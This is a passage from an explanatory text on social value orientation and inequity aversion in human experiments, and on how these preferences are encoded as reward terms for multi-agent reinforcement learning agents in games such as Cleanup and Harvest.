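Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, analysed answers from 8,021 people, mostly students, in 31 countries and regions. On the social value orientation slider measure, 55.8% were prosocial, 41.6% individualistic and 2.7% competitive. De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, followed a random subset of a representative Dutch panel. Between 67% and 76% were prosocial or altruistic, depending on the month, with only a handful in the altruistic category.

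The average Dutch respondent gave 84.7 to themselves and 68.8 to the other person, with a mean angle of 28.4°. But scores clustered around two peaks, near 8° and 35°, so the average falls between the two most common kinds of respondent. The lower peak is close to the score of people who consistently maximize their own outcome. The higher peak is close to the score of people who consistently maximize the sum of their own outcome and the other person's, with the other person's multiplied by a weight between 0.43 and 1.

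The small number of competitors is partly due to the design of the slider measure. On four of its six items, competitive and individualistic people have the same best choice, so many competitors are classified as individualistic. Using the slider measure to check for spite could therefore undercount it. Liu and colleagues also gave their participants the other widely used task, the triple dominance measure, and it classified 13.7% of the people it could place as competitive. In each of its nine items, respondents choose between an equal split, such as 480 each, a larger amount for themselves (540, with 280 for the other person), and a larger lead over the other person (480 to 80).

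### How stable the scores are

Murphy and colleagues tested 46 people twice, a week apart, and the two sets of angles had a correlation of 0.92. (A correlation of 1 means one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help at all.) Later studies with more people found lower correlations, including 0.66 to 0.84 between the Dutch panel's monthly scores.

The longest study is by Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*. They started with 1,009 American online workers in 2015 and still had 397 four years later. They measured how well people kept their rank in the group:

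| Measure | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Slider measure | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Dictator game (dividing 100 points with a stranger) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Self-reported altruistic acts | 0.70 | 0.71 |

SVO is therefore more stable than behaviour in a single game, but less stable than most personality traits, such as extraversion. Frei and colleagues also compared individual items and concluded that people are steadier about whether to take others into account than about how much. Items about whether to consider the other person at all were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.55 after four years for the choice between altruism and competition. The correlation was only 0.24 for the choice between prosocial and altruistic allocations, which is about how far to go.

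Part of that difference may arise because answers to some items varied too little to show much correlation. In the Dutch panel, almost everyone chose the end of item 2 that was best for both people. Still, the evidence is weakest on how much weight to give others' outcomes, which a designer needs to know to choose a number for an agent.

### How well SVO predicts cooperation

Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 82 studies and found an average correlation of 0.30 between SVO and cooperation. If half of a group is prosocial and half of the group cooperates, a correlation of 0.30 means that 65% of the prosocial people cooperate, compared with 35% of the others.

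A larger meta-analysis by Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, compared 51 personality traits across six kinds of economic games. SVO had the highest correlation with prosocial behaviour, at 0.26 across 248 samples. Most of the other traits that predicted prosocial behaviour had correlations well below 0.2. However, results varied so much between studies that the true correlation for SVO in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.53.

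How strongly social value orientation (SVO) correlates with behaviour depends largely on the situation. SVO correlated with behaviour at 0.28 to 0.40 in games that gave people a clear chance to exploit someone, such as social dilemmas and the dictator game. The correlation was about zero for responders in the ultimatum game, who can only accept the share that another player offers or reject it and leave both with nothing. Responders have no way to gain at the other player's expense, so their choices give little indication of how much weight they place on that player's outcome.

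The two meta-analyses differ on whether paying participants affects the correlation. Balliet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 when participants weren't paid and 0.23 when they were, while Thielmann and colleagues found that payment made no clear difference for SVO. When Murphy and colleagues had 100 people play a prisoner's dilemma with a chance of real payment, the correlation was 0.24. This supports the lower figure when the stakes are real, but one small study isn't enough to settle the question.

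Thielmann and colleagues also warn that SVO probably predicts behaviour in games so well partly because the SVO tasks are game-like. The connection seems weaker outside the laboratory. Researchers routinely find weak relationships there, which led Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, to compare both games and SVO with people's reports of their donations, commuting and environmental behaviour. Slider scores in the American panel were also only weakly related to self-reported prosocial acts, so an SVO score is a rough guide even to the behaviour of the people it describes.

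### What people care about

Social value orientation (SVO) measures how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcomes, but it gives little information about which distribution they think is best. Economists have tested these preferences more directly, and much of the early evidence seemed to support inequity aversion, a dislike of having either less or more than others.

In the ultimatum game, proposers usually offer between a quarter and half of the money, and responders tend to reject offers below about 20%. A rejection leaves both players with nothing, which lowers both the total and the lowest outcome, so neither the utilitarian sum nor maximin can explain it. Inequity aversion can, because a responder who dislikes being far behind may prefer that both players get nothing. But responders may also reject offers to punish the proposer for being unkind.

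In the dictator game, people give away about 20% of the money on average, and more than 60% give something. Fear of rejection can't explain this, because the recipient can't reject the offer, but several other motives could. The game doesn't test whether people care about the total, which is the same however the dictator divides it. It also can't separate a preference for equality from a wish to help the worse-off person, because a more equal split satisfies both.

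In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) gave participants choices that separate these motives. In one, a person would get 400 either way and chose whether someone else got 400 or 750. Inequity aversion favours 400 each, but 69% chose to give the other person 750. In another, participants could raise the other person's payoff from 400 to 750 by lowering their own from 400 to 375. Self-interest, equality and maximin all favour keeping 400 each, yet about half of the participants made the sacrifice, which is hard to explain without some concern for the total.

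In one proposed model, people combine their own payoff with a measure of social welfare, which mixes the total payoff with the lowest payoff, and they care less about others who are ahead of them. The social welfare measure often ranks a middle option highest. In the three-person example, B scores highest if the lowest payoff gets between 0.75 and 3 times as much weight as the total. Below that range A scores highest, and above it C does.

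Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, reached a similar conclusion with groups of three. One person in each group chose between three ways to divide money, and in most versions that person's own payoff was the same in all three. A combination of concern for the total, concern for the worst-off (maximin) and self-interest could explain most of the choices. Inequity aversion predicted choices well mainly where it made the same prediction as maximin.

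However, their participants were students of economics and business. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt replied in 2006 that people from other backgrounds cared much less about the total and more about equality. So the experiments don't show that humans in general prefer efficiency to equality.

Later evidence also suggests a mixture of motives. Thielmann and colleagues found that a person's inequality aversion correlated at only 0.13 with prosocial behaviour across all games, though at 0.22 in the dictator game. These correlations and the near-even split among Murphy and colleagues' prosocial participants make it unlikely that one social welfare function describes most people. Inequality aversion motivates some people, but a designer can't justify building it into an agent simply on the grounds that people in general have it.

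### Should a machine weigh others as people do?

None of these experiments was about how machines should behave. A designer needs another premise to conclude from them that an agent should give strangers the same weight people do, and whether a good one exists depends on the agent's job.

The case for matching people is strongest when an agent acts on someone's behalf. A person who would willingly split a gain with a business partner probably doesn't want their assistant to fight for every cent. Their social value orientation (SVO) is evidence of what they want the agent to do, much as their taste in hotels would be. If a person puts more weight on their own gain than on their partner's, an agent that weighted the two equally would give away money the person wanted to keep.

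An agent that weighs others' outcomes about as much as people do is also easier to deal with, because people can predict its behaviour from the consideration they already expect from strangers. A moderate weight on others may also give the agent some protection from the exploitation that Peysakhovich and Lerer warned about, since very generous agents are easier to exploit. But many people also protect themselves by cooperating only if others do, and an agent that copied their average weight without this condition would lack that protection.

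In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave language models the social value orientation (SVO) profiles of human participants in a game where two players take turns choosing whether to stop and take the larger share of a growing sum or pass. The models' choices became more like those of the human group. "Alignment" in the title means resemblance to human behaviour, so a model that accurately imitates a selfish participant counts as a success. That standard suits simulations of people, but a designer choosing how an agent should treat people has a different goal.

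The main objection to using human weights as a general target is that they include people's partiality towards themselves. This may be reasonable in a person, who has their own life to lead, but it is less clear what should count as "self" for an AI agent. If it is the company that runs the agent, copying a typical human weight gives the company's interests the priority that people give their own. Harsanyi's distinction between subjective and ethical preferences applies here, because a person can keep most of the money in a slider task and still think that a public agency's software should treat everyone equally.

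It is also unclear which humans the designer should copy. Using the average would produce an agent unlike either of the two main groups. Copying the full distribution would produce some agents that care about others and many that don't, so a customer's treatment would depend on which agent they got. Leaving out the selfish and competitive people might be sensible, but the designer would then be using an ethical standard to select the data, and that standard, more than the data, would determine how the agent weighs others' outcomes.

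Finally, the slider measure involves two people, while an agent may affect thousands. Suppose an agent gives its owner a weight of 1 and others a weight of 0.5, and it can gain 1 unit for its owner by taking 1 unit from each of 1,000 customers. If the 0.5 applies to the customers' average outcome, the agent goes ahead, because 1 − 0.5 is positive. If it applies to each customer separately, their losses count for 500 and the agent refuses. The two rules give the same result when there is only one other person, so the designer can't use the slider measure to choose between them.

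Tests like Engelmann and Strobel's, where people divide money among others without affecting their own payoff, are more useful to a designer of such an agent because they remove most of the self-interest and involve more than one other person. But people disagree in these tests too, and their answers seem to depend on what they have studied.

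## Penalising inequality in the agent's reward

Inequity aversion describes only some of the people in those experiments, but it comes with a simple formula that a designer can add to an agent's reward. In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed it to explain why people share fairly in some laboratory games and act selfishly in others. In a group of n people, person i's utility is

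Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' leads over i) − β/(n − 1) × (the sum of i's leads over the others).

Here xᵢ is the person's own outcome, α is their aversion to being behind, and β is their aversion to being ahead. Dividing by n − 1 keeps the penalties from growing just because the group is larger.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, since people generally mind being behind more than being ahead, and that β is at least 0 and below 1. With two people, someone who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. With a β of 1, they would throw a dollar away just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider very implausible. Fehr and Schmidt set no upper limit on α. Someone who is behind and has an α of 4 would pay a dollar to make the richer person lose $1.25.

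In larger groups, people need a higher β before they will share. Giving one person a dollar narrows the giver's lead over that person by two dollars, but over everyone else by only one. Someone who is well ahead of everybody will therefore give a dollar to one other person only if β is above 2/3 in a group of three, or above 0.8 in a group of five.

In the three-person example, the first and third people score the situations like this:

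| Situation | Outcomes | Person 1's utility | Person 3's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 1 | 10 − 4.5β | 1 − 9α |
| B | 7, 6, 5 | 7 − 1.5β | 5 − 1.5α |
| C | 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Everyone at 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first person prefers A for any β below 1, and A, B and C all score 5.5 when β is exactly 1. The third person prefers C whatever α is. Each would make the same choice if purely selfish, so the penalties don't change anyone's favourite here, though they do matter for the last row.

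### The levelling-down objection

The third person gets 1 both in A and when everyone gets 1. But their utility in A is 1 − 9α, so for any α above 0 they would rather the other two lost 9 each. With an α of 0.5, their utility in A is −3.5, and they would even prefer that everyone had nothing.

Philosophers call this levelling down, and they use it as an objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. *Another Defence of the Priority View* (Parfit, 2012) gives the example of a population in which some people have good eyesight and others are partly blind. If inequality is bad in itself, it would be better in one way if everyone became completely blind.

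Moderate egalitarians accept this but say universal blindness would still be worse overall, because equality isn't the only thing that matters. Parfit finds this reply inadequate because a moral theory should also be right about which facts make an outcome better, and many people can't believe there is anything good about everyone going blind. He thinks the objection has considerable force but isn't decisive.

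In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin defends egalitarianism by attacking a principle that he thinks gives the objection most of its force. This principle, which he calls the Slogan, holds that a change can make things worse in some way only if it is worse for somebody. Temkin rejects it because it conflicts with other ideals, such as that people should fare as well as they deserve. If it can be bad for wrongdoers to prosper even when this harms nobody, then unfairness can also be bad even when it harms nobody.

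Parfit answers that the objection doesn't need such a general principle. Someone can believe that deserved punishment is good even if it benefits no one, and still see nothing good in making everyone blind. The remaining disagreement is about whether undeserved inequality is bad in itself.

The moderate reply doesn't work for the Fehr–Schmidt formula, because the third person ranks levelling down as better overall, not just in one respect. Parfit's prioritarian view avoids the problem because it never counts a loss that helps nobody as an improvement. The earlier family of functions with the parameter g also meets this condition whenever g is finite.

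Levelling down can still be useful as a threat. In the ultimatum game, a responder with an α of 0.5 rejects any offer below 25%, leaving both players with nothing. A selfish proposer who expects this will offer more. Fehr and Schmidt show that a few inequity-averse players can give a selfish majority a reason to contribute to a public good, but that under other conditions a single selfish player can lead everyone else to contribute nothing. Learning agents show similar patterns.

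### From one person's view to an impartial one

The formula is a social preference, not a social welfare function, because it measures inequality from one person's position. Fehr and Schmidt call it "self-centered" because people compare themselves with each of the others but ignore inequality among them. Someone with 10 has the same utility whether the other two have 5 each or one has 9 and the other has 1, since that person's leads over the other two add up to 10 in both cases. The first and third people also give A very different scores, so someone still has to combine those scores.

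One way to do so is to add up everyone's utilities. Each gap between two people then counts once with weight α, for the person behind, and once with weight β, for the person ahead. If k = α + β is the same for everyone, the total is

the sum of outcomes − k/(n − 1) × (the sum of the gaps between all pairs).

This score is impartial because it stays the same when people trade places. A scores 21 − 9k, B scores 18 − 2k and C scores 16.5. A ranks first if k is below about 0.43, B if k is between about 0.43 and 0.75, and C if k is higher.

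A designer can implement the moderate egalitarian's position by keeping k below 1. Inequality then counts against a situation, but never enough to justify levelling down, because any loss that benefits nobody still lowers the score. Giving each agent its own Fehr–Schmidt reward doesn't have this effect, because each agent then pursues its own utility rather than the total.

### Penalties in games that unfold over time

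Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares final payoffs, but in Cleanup and Harvest different agents receive rewards at different steps. If agents compared only their latest rewards, one that had just eaten an apple would be ahead for a single step and then equal again. Hughes and colleagues solved this by giving each agent a reward trace, which is a running total that fades:

new trace = γλ × old trace + latest reward.

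Here γ is the discount factor, and λ is a second number that controls how fast the trace fades. At every step, each agent receives its ordinary reward minus the two inequity penalties, which it calculates from the traces. Every agent can see all the traces.

Because the agent incurs the penalties at every step, its α and β don't mean what they mean in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of trace with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, so an apple's contribution to the trace halves about every six steps and adds up to about 9.2 over time. An agent that stays ahead of everyone and has a β of 0.05 therefore loses a total of about 0.46 for eating an apple worth 1. If λ were 0.98, it would lose about 1.7, which is more than the apple is worth. An auditor therefore can't judge from β alone how severe the penalty is.

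If the inequality penalty is too severe, agents can level down, reducing inequality by refusing to eat and so lowering their own rewards. This happened in Cleanup when Mohamed and colleagues trained agents with a strong penalty for being ahead.

Cleanup and Harvest are hard to learn partly because defecting is rewarded immediately, while the damage comes later. By the time apples become scarce, an agent has taken many actions and can't easily tell which ones caused the shortage. Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion works as an "early warning system". An agent that gets ahead by defecting loses reward while it is doing so, and agents that have fallen behind may fine it at about the same time.

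They support this with a simple model of a large group. Suppose that in the short run cooperators earn 1 and defectors earn 2, but a defector loses 2 for every unit it is ahead of the group's average. If a share p of the group cooperates, the average is 2 − p, so a defector is ahead by p and ends up with 2 − 2p. Once more than half of the group cooperates, a defector ends up with less than a cooperator even in the short run. When few agents cooperate, however, a defector is barely ahead of the average and loses little. Aversion to being ahead can therefore sustain existing cooperation, but it helps much less in starting it.

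The penalty per unit of lead must be above 1 for this to work. Fehr and Schmidt's limit on β rules that out for a single comparison, but a penalty the agent incurs repeatedly can exceed 1 in total even if β is small.

### What each kind of aversion achieved

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents. They tried a range of values and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Selfish agents with the same learning algorithm failed to cooperate in either game. The two kinds of aversion had nearly opposite effects:

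| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to being ahead | Large improvement when all five agents have it | Small improvement when all five agents have it |
| Aversion to being behind | No improvement | Large improvement, even with only one such agent |

In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by clearing waste, because this produces apples for the others. In the successful groups, two of the five agents consistently cleaned a lot. Aversion to being behind gives agents a reason to fine whoever is ahead, but fines don't make cleaning more rewarding.

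In Harvest, agents have to hold back rather than do extra work. The penalty for being ahead is a noisy signal because who is ahead depends on the exact layout of the apples, which changes quickly. Fines are a clearer signal because agents receive them just as they are eating too much. A single agent whose reward falls when it is behind can police the whole group with fines.

This policing lowers the group's total reward, since each hit takes away as much as 51 apples would add. Hughes and colleagues describe the result as cooperation achieved "in a grossly inefficient manner", because the group ate many more apples but lost a huge amount of reward to fines. In a harvest game that Mohamed and colleagues used, a group with inequity aversion ended up with a collective return far below zero.

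The best evidence that timing matters is a test in which the researchers delayed the penalties. The agents were still averse to inequality, but the benefit disappeared in Cleanup, and effective policing in Harvest depended on the penalty arriving while others were eating too much. An agent penalised for inequality only at the end of an episode would probably learn much less from it.

Agents that dislike being ahead are also easy to exploit. Hughes and colleagues found that these agents had to make up most of the group for Cleanup to go well, because a selfish agent can stay in the field while the others clean. A company that controls only one of several agents therefore can't rely on this aversion alone to produce cooperation.

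**Levelling down by learning agents.** The researchers also built a small game with two agents in separate rooms, where one agent started with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the apples the richer one hadn't yet collected. Pressing it gave the poorer agent nothing. Selfish agents didn't press it, but agents averse to being behind did. In two related games, agents averse to being ahead pressed buttons that gave apples to the other agent, even when the apples came from their own supply.

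### More equal without being more productive

An agent can also reduce inequality by sharing what exists instead of producing more. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. Inequity-averse pairs scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 means complete equality, compared with 0.34 for selfish pairs. But they cleaned about as much as the selfish pairs, and their total reward was only slightly higher, at about 140 per episode compared with 120. The agent that cleaned less mostly left some apples for the other.

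In Harvest, the inequity-averse pair earned a total of about 430, less than the selfish pair's 490. These figures come from a single run of each method, so the difference may be chance. The penalties may not have helped because the selfish agents both ate too much, so their rewards were already almost equal. When everyone defects to the same extent, nobody is ahead or behind, and the penalties are close to zero.

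Wei and colleagues proposed an objective that increases whenever either agent's return does. In Cleanup, each agent weighted its own return by 0.3 and its partner's by 0.7, and combined them with a function equivalent to the one in the earlier family with g = 0.8. These pairs earned about 310 per episode, and both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for inequity aversion. The new objective also used future returns, whereas inequity aversion used past rewards, so the choice of function may not explain the whole difference.

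### When agents face unequal incentives

In all these experiments except the small button games, every agent had the same opportunities, so an agent that was ahead had often taken more than its share or left the work to others. Demir and colleagues point out that we can't infer this from an agent's lead when agents differ in what they can do or in what they earn for doing it.

They give the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a prior conviction that adds five years to any sentence:

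| What the prisoners do | Years for the first prisoner | Years for the prisoner with the conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 1 | 6 |
| Only the first betrays | 0 | 8 |
| Only the one with the conviction betrays | 3 | 5 |
| Both betray | 2 | 7 |

If the prisoner with the conviction betrays a silent partner, the betrayer serves five years and the partner serves three. Comparing the raw sentences makes the betrayer look like the disadvantaged party.

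Inequity aversion then makes the dilemma worse. Whatever the first prisoner does, the second saves a year by betraying and also narrows the gap between their sentences by three years. If the second prisoner dislikes being behind, the advantage of betraying rises from 1 to 1 + 3α. The first prisoner is ahead even when betrayed, so an aversion to being ahead makes this prisoner feel bad about being the victim.

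Demir and colleagues found a similar problem in Harvest. Five of the ten agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. A hit from the beam removed an agent for 25 steps instead of fining it. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. With a related preference based on social value orientation, the low earners targeted the high earners with their beams.

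The researchers' main correction is to rescale each agent's trace so that the lowest and highest values that agent has reached so far become 0 and 1. In the prison example, the prisoners each score 0.67 if both stay silent and 0.33 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer scores 1 and the victim scores 0, so the comparison now shows who is exploiting whom.

Demir and colleagues made two other changes. First, agents can have different penalty weights, so that those with more influence face a stricter standard. In Harvest, for example, the penalties were multiplied by 6 for high earners and by 4 for low earners. Second, agents no longer rely on constant access to everyone's trace. Each agent sees how nearby agents are doing and gets older information about the rest from those neighbours.

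With all three changes, both kinds of agent took an active part in Harvest and attacked each other less. The researchers also tested Coins, a two-agent game in which each agent can take its own coins harmlessly or take the other's at the other's expense. When coins were worth more to one agent than to the other, both agents learned to collect only their own coins under the corrected version of inequity aversion, and learned this faster than under the original version. The researchers tested the changes together, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed.

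The correction also means that a low earner at the top of its own range counts as equal to a high earner at the top of its range, even though the high earner gets three times as much per apple. This makes sense if the designer wants a training signal that discourages exploitation, but not if the designer thinks the difference in earnings is itself unfair, because the penalty no longer responds to that difference.

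An agent's past range can also be misleading. An agent that has never had a chance to earn much will score near 1 whenever it matches its previous best, much like the deprived people in Sen's argument who have learned to be satisfied with little.

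## Setting the weight on others with an SVO angle

An inequity-averse agent responds to the gaps between its own outcome and others'. To make an agent value others' gains directly, a designer can instead give it a social value orientation (SVO) and set its strength with a single number, the angle. Researchers have built this angle into training in two main ways, and the same angle can lead to very different behaviour in each.

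### The projection and penalty versions

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, combine an agent's own reward with the average reward of the others:

Uᵢ = cos θ × (own reward) + sin θ × (the others' average reward).

At θ = 0° the agent is selfish, at 45° it weighs its own reward and the others' average equally, and at 90° it counts only the others' average. At a negative angle, the agent gains from others' losses. The formula is called a projection because it measures how far a result lies along a line at angle θ on a graph with the agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and the others' average on the vertical. The formula follows a model of human preferences that the psychologists Griesinger and Livingston published in 1973.

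McKee, Bai and Fiske trained pairs of agents in Coins, where taking the other agent's coin gives the taker a reward of 1 and the other agent a reward of −2. Under the formula, taking that coin stops being worthwhile once tan θ exceeds 1/2, which happens at about 27°. Agents at 0° took coins of both colours and had a collective return of about zero. Agents at 45° learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to leave the other agent's coins alone, and their collective return rose well above zero.

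An earlier version treats the angle as a target. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, first calculate a reward angle, which describes how rewards are actually divided:

reward angle = arctan(the others' average reward / own reward).

The agent then receives its own reward minus a penalty for missing the target:

Uᵢ = own reward − w × |target angle − reward angle|.

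The number w sets the strength of the penalty, which depends only on the ratio of the rewards. The penalty is therefore the same whether both agents get 10 or both get 1, and with a target of 45° it is zero. The agent still prefers 10 for itself, but the other agent's extra 9 adds nothing to its score. Under the projection version, the two results score 14.1 and 1.4.

The penalty version can also favour levelling down. In situation A of the three-person example, the third person has 1 and the others average 10, so the third person's reward angle is 84°. If everyone had 1, it would be 45°. An agent in the third person's place with a target of 45° would therefore prefer the others to lose 9 each, as an inequity-averse agent would. The projection version never has this effect at angles from 0° to 90°, because a loss to others can't raise the score.

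The reward angle can also be misleading when rewards are negative. *Fairness over Equality* points out that an agent that gains while others lose can have the same negative angle as one that loses while others gain, although the first is selfish and the second highly altruistic. With the formula as written, two agents that each have a reward of −3 get an angle of 45°, which exactly matches a target of 45°. This matters in Cleanup and Harvest because fines often make rewards negative.

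The penalty version also needs a fading total of past rewards, like the one Hughes and colleagues used for inequity aversion, because in most steps an agent and its neighbours receive no reward. The projection version adds rewards up, so apart from discounting, its total doesn't depend on when they arrive.

Both versions are still in use, and there are others. Guo and colleagues included the penalty version in SocialJax as a standard baseline. Mohamed and colleagues add a projection term to the agent's ordinary objective instead of replacing it, so the agent's own outcome counts twice. When they apply the term to policy updates with a strength of 1, they in effect halve the angle, so a stated 45° works like 22.5°, and a stated 90° gives the agent's own outcome as much weight as the others' average.

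### Equal weight depends on the size of the group

Designers often describe 45° as giving equal weight to self and others. In the projection version, that is true of the others' average, but it is true of each individual only when there are two agents. In a group of n agents, each of the others gets a weight of sin θ/(n − 1), while the agent's own reward gets cos θ. These are equal when

tan θ = n − 1.

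| Agents in the group | Angle for equal weight per agent | Weight on each other agent at 45°, relative to self |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45° | 1 |
| 3 | 63° | 1/2 |
| 5 | 76° | 1/4 |
| 7 | 81° | 1/6 |
| 1,001 | 89.94° | 1/1,000 |

In a team of five agents at 45°, each agent therefore values its own apple as much as four apples eaten by a teammate, so the team is much more self-interested than you would expect from the label. If a designer copied the Dutch panel's average slider score of 28° into the formula, each agent would give each teammate only about 13% of the weight it gives itself.

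In large groups, the angle is awkward to use. With 1,000 customers, an agent at 89° sounds almost perfectly altruistic, but it gives each customer only about 6% as much weight as itself. It is clearer to choose the weight per person first and then calculate the angle.

The same conversion works for reward sharing. If an agent keeps a share s of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others, the matching angle satisfies tan θ = (1 − s)/s. Willis and colleagues' seven agents achieved full cooperation at shares that correspond to about 68° in Harvest and 72° in Cleanup. Both angles are well above 45° but below the 81° at which the objective becomes a utilitarian sum.

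In the three-person example, an agent using the projection version would make these choices in each person's place:

| Angle | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | A | A | C |
| 45° | A | A | B |
| 63° (equal weight) | A | A | A |
| 90° | indifferent | B | A |

At 63° all three must agree because each maximizes the sum. At 90° they disagree again because each leaves themselves out. The first person is indifferent because the other two average 5.5 in every situation. They have 10 and 1 in A and 5.5 each in C, but the formula uses only their average, so even a perfectly altruistic angle doesn't protect the worst-off.

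The penalty version can lead to a different choice in the same case. With a target of 90°, the first person's penalty is lowest in C only because that person has the least there. If w is large enough, the agent chooses C and gives up 4.5 units, although the others' average stays the same.

### Inequity aversion as an angle that switches

With two people, one can rewrite Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion as a projection. Someone who is ahead has a utility of

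own − β × (own − other's) = (1 − β) × own + β × other's,

which corresponds to an angle with tan θ = β/(1 − β). Someone who is behind has a utility of

own − α × (other's − own) = (1 + α) × own − α × other's,

so tan θ = −α/(1 + α). With β = 0.5 and α = 1, the angle is 45° when the person is ahead and about −27° when behind. The same person is thus a utilitarian in one position and a competitor in the other. However large α is, the negative angle never goes beyond −45°, where the person cares only about the difference between the two outcomes.

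A fixed positive angle avoids levelling down because it keeps the weight on others positive. A designer can also choose an option between a fixed angle and one that turns negative. In Charness and Rabin's model, people care less about others who are ahead of them, which corresponds to an angle that gets smaller when a person is behind but can stay positive.

Switching has the advantage that it can make cooperation conditional. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player with a fixed angle cooperates with a cooperator only above about 34°, and with a defector above about 14°. Any angle high enough to sustain mutual cooperation therefore also makes the player cooperate with someone who always defects. But an inequity-averse player with a β above 0.4 cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector.

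In larger groups, no single angle can represent inequity aversion, because an SVO formula gives everyone else the same weight. An inequity-averse agent in the middle puts a positive weight on those who have less and a negative weight on those who have more. Gao and Ventresca (2026) also use unequal weights in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, but base them on an agent's position in a social network. Their agents add up the rewards of selected neighbours rather than averaging everyone's, so the weight on each neighbour doesn't shrink as the number of neighbours grows.

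### Uniform and mixed populations

The agents in a group don't all need to have the same angle. McKee, Gemp and colleagues compared uniform populations with mixed ones, using the penalty version. Each population had 30 agents, and the researchers drew five at random for each episode to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies only when an agent eats its last apple.

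For each game, they trained four uniform populations at each of three angles. They also trained 16 mixed populations around each of five average angles, drawing the agents' angles from a bell curve with a standard deviation between about 6° and 11°. The table gives average collective returns, with standard deviations in brackets. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means everyone earned the same.

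| Population | HarvestPatch return | Equality | Cleanup return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 587.6 (101.7) | 0.90 | −9.9 (11.7) | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 665.9 (52.4) | **0.97** | 1.1 (2.1) | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | **1,552.7** (248.2) | 0.29 | 563.8 (235.2) | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553.4 (574.6) | 0.90 | −0.1 (5.7) | 0.34 |
| Mixed, average 30° | 658.7 (107.1) | 0.94 | 2.0 (2.4) | 0.40 |
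| Mixed, average 45° | 764.1 (236.3) | 0.95 | 6.3 (7.1) | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 860.9 (121.5) | 0.91 | 318.5 (335.0) | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 (232.6) | 0.76 | **1,938.5** (560.6) | **0.87** |

The returns seem to be totals for all 30 agents, since no other reading fits the much smaller returns reported for individual agents. If so, the best Cleanup result is about 65 per agent.

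In Cleanup, earnings rose sharply once a population's average angle reached 60°. Below that, both uniform and mixed populations earned almost nothing. A target of 45° probably gives agents little reason to start cleaning because their rewards are already equal when nobody has any apples. In HarvestPatch, agents could eat from the start, and higher angles mainly helped them keep the patches alive.

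The researchers also compared median return, the amount earned by the agent in the middle of the population. A high total that goes to a few agents doesn't raise the median. In HarvestPatch, median return averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the averages were 14.4 and 4.2. Both differences were statistically significant.

### Why uniform altruists split into givers and takers

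The uniform populations at 90° earned high total rewards but divided them very unequally. McKee and colleagues explain this as a form of the lazy-agent problem. Most agents supported the group and earned little, while a few specialised in eating what the others made possible.

The penalty formula makes this split attractive. Suppose five agents all have a target of 90°. If they share the apples equally, each has a reward angle of 45° and misses the target by 45°. If four clean and one eats everything, the four cleaners hit the target exactly, because they have nothing while the others' average is positive. The eater misses by 90°, but it gets all the apples, and its own reward still counts in the formula. The average miss falls from 45° to 18°. The five can't all hit the target, because an agent hits it only when it has nothing and someone else eats.

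Kelley and Thibaut had noticed something similar in games between two people. When one player tries to maximize the other's outcome, the other often does better by pursuing their own outcome. For example, if two people each insist that the other take the last apple, neither of them eats it.

In a mixed population, agents differ in how willing they are to compromise, which may help them settle who does what. The researchers examined this in one successful population from each game, with an average angle of 75°. In Cleanup, agents with higher angles removed more waste and more often left for the river while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch and kept farther from other agents, making it less likely that several would strip the same patch. In both games, though, agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

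### How much of this is due to diversity

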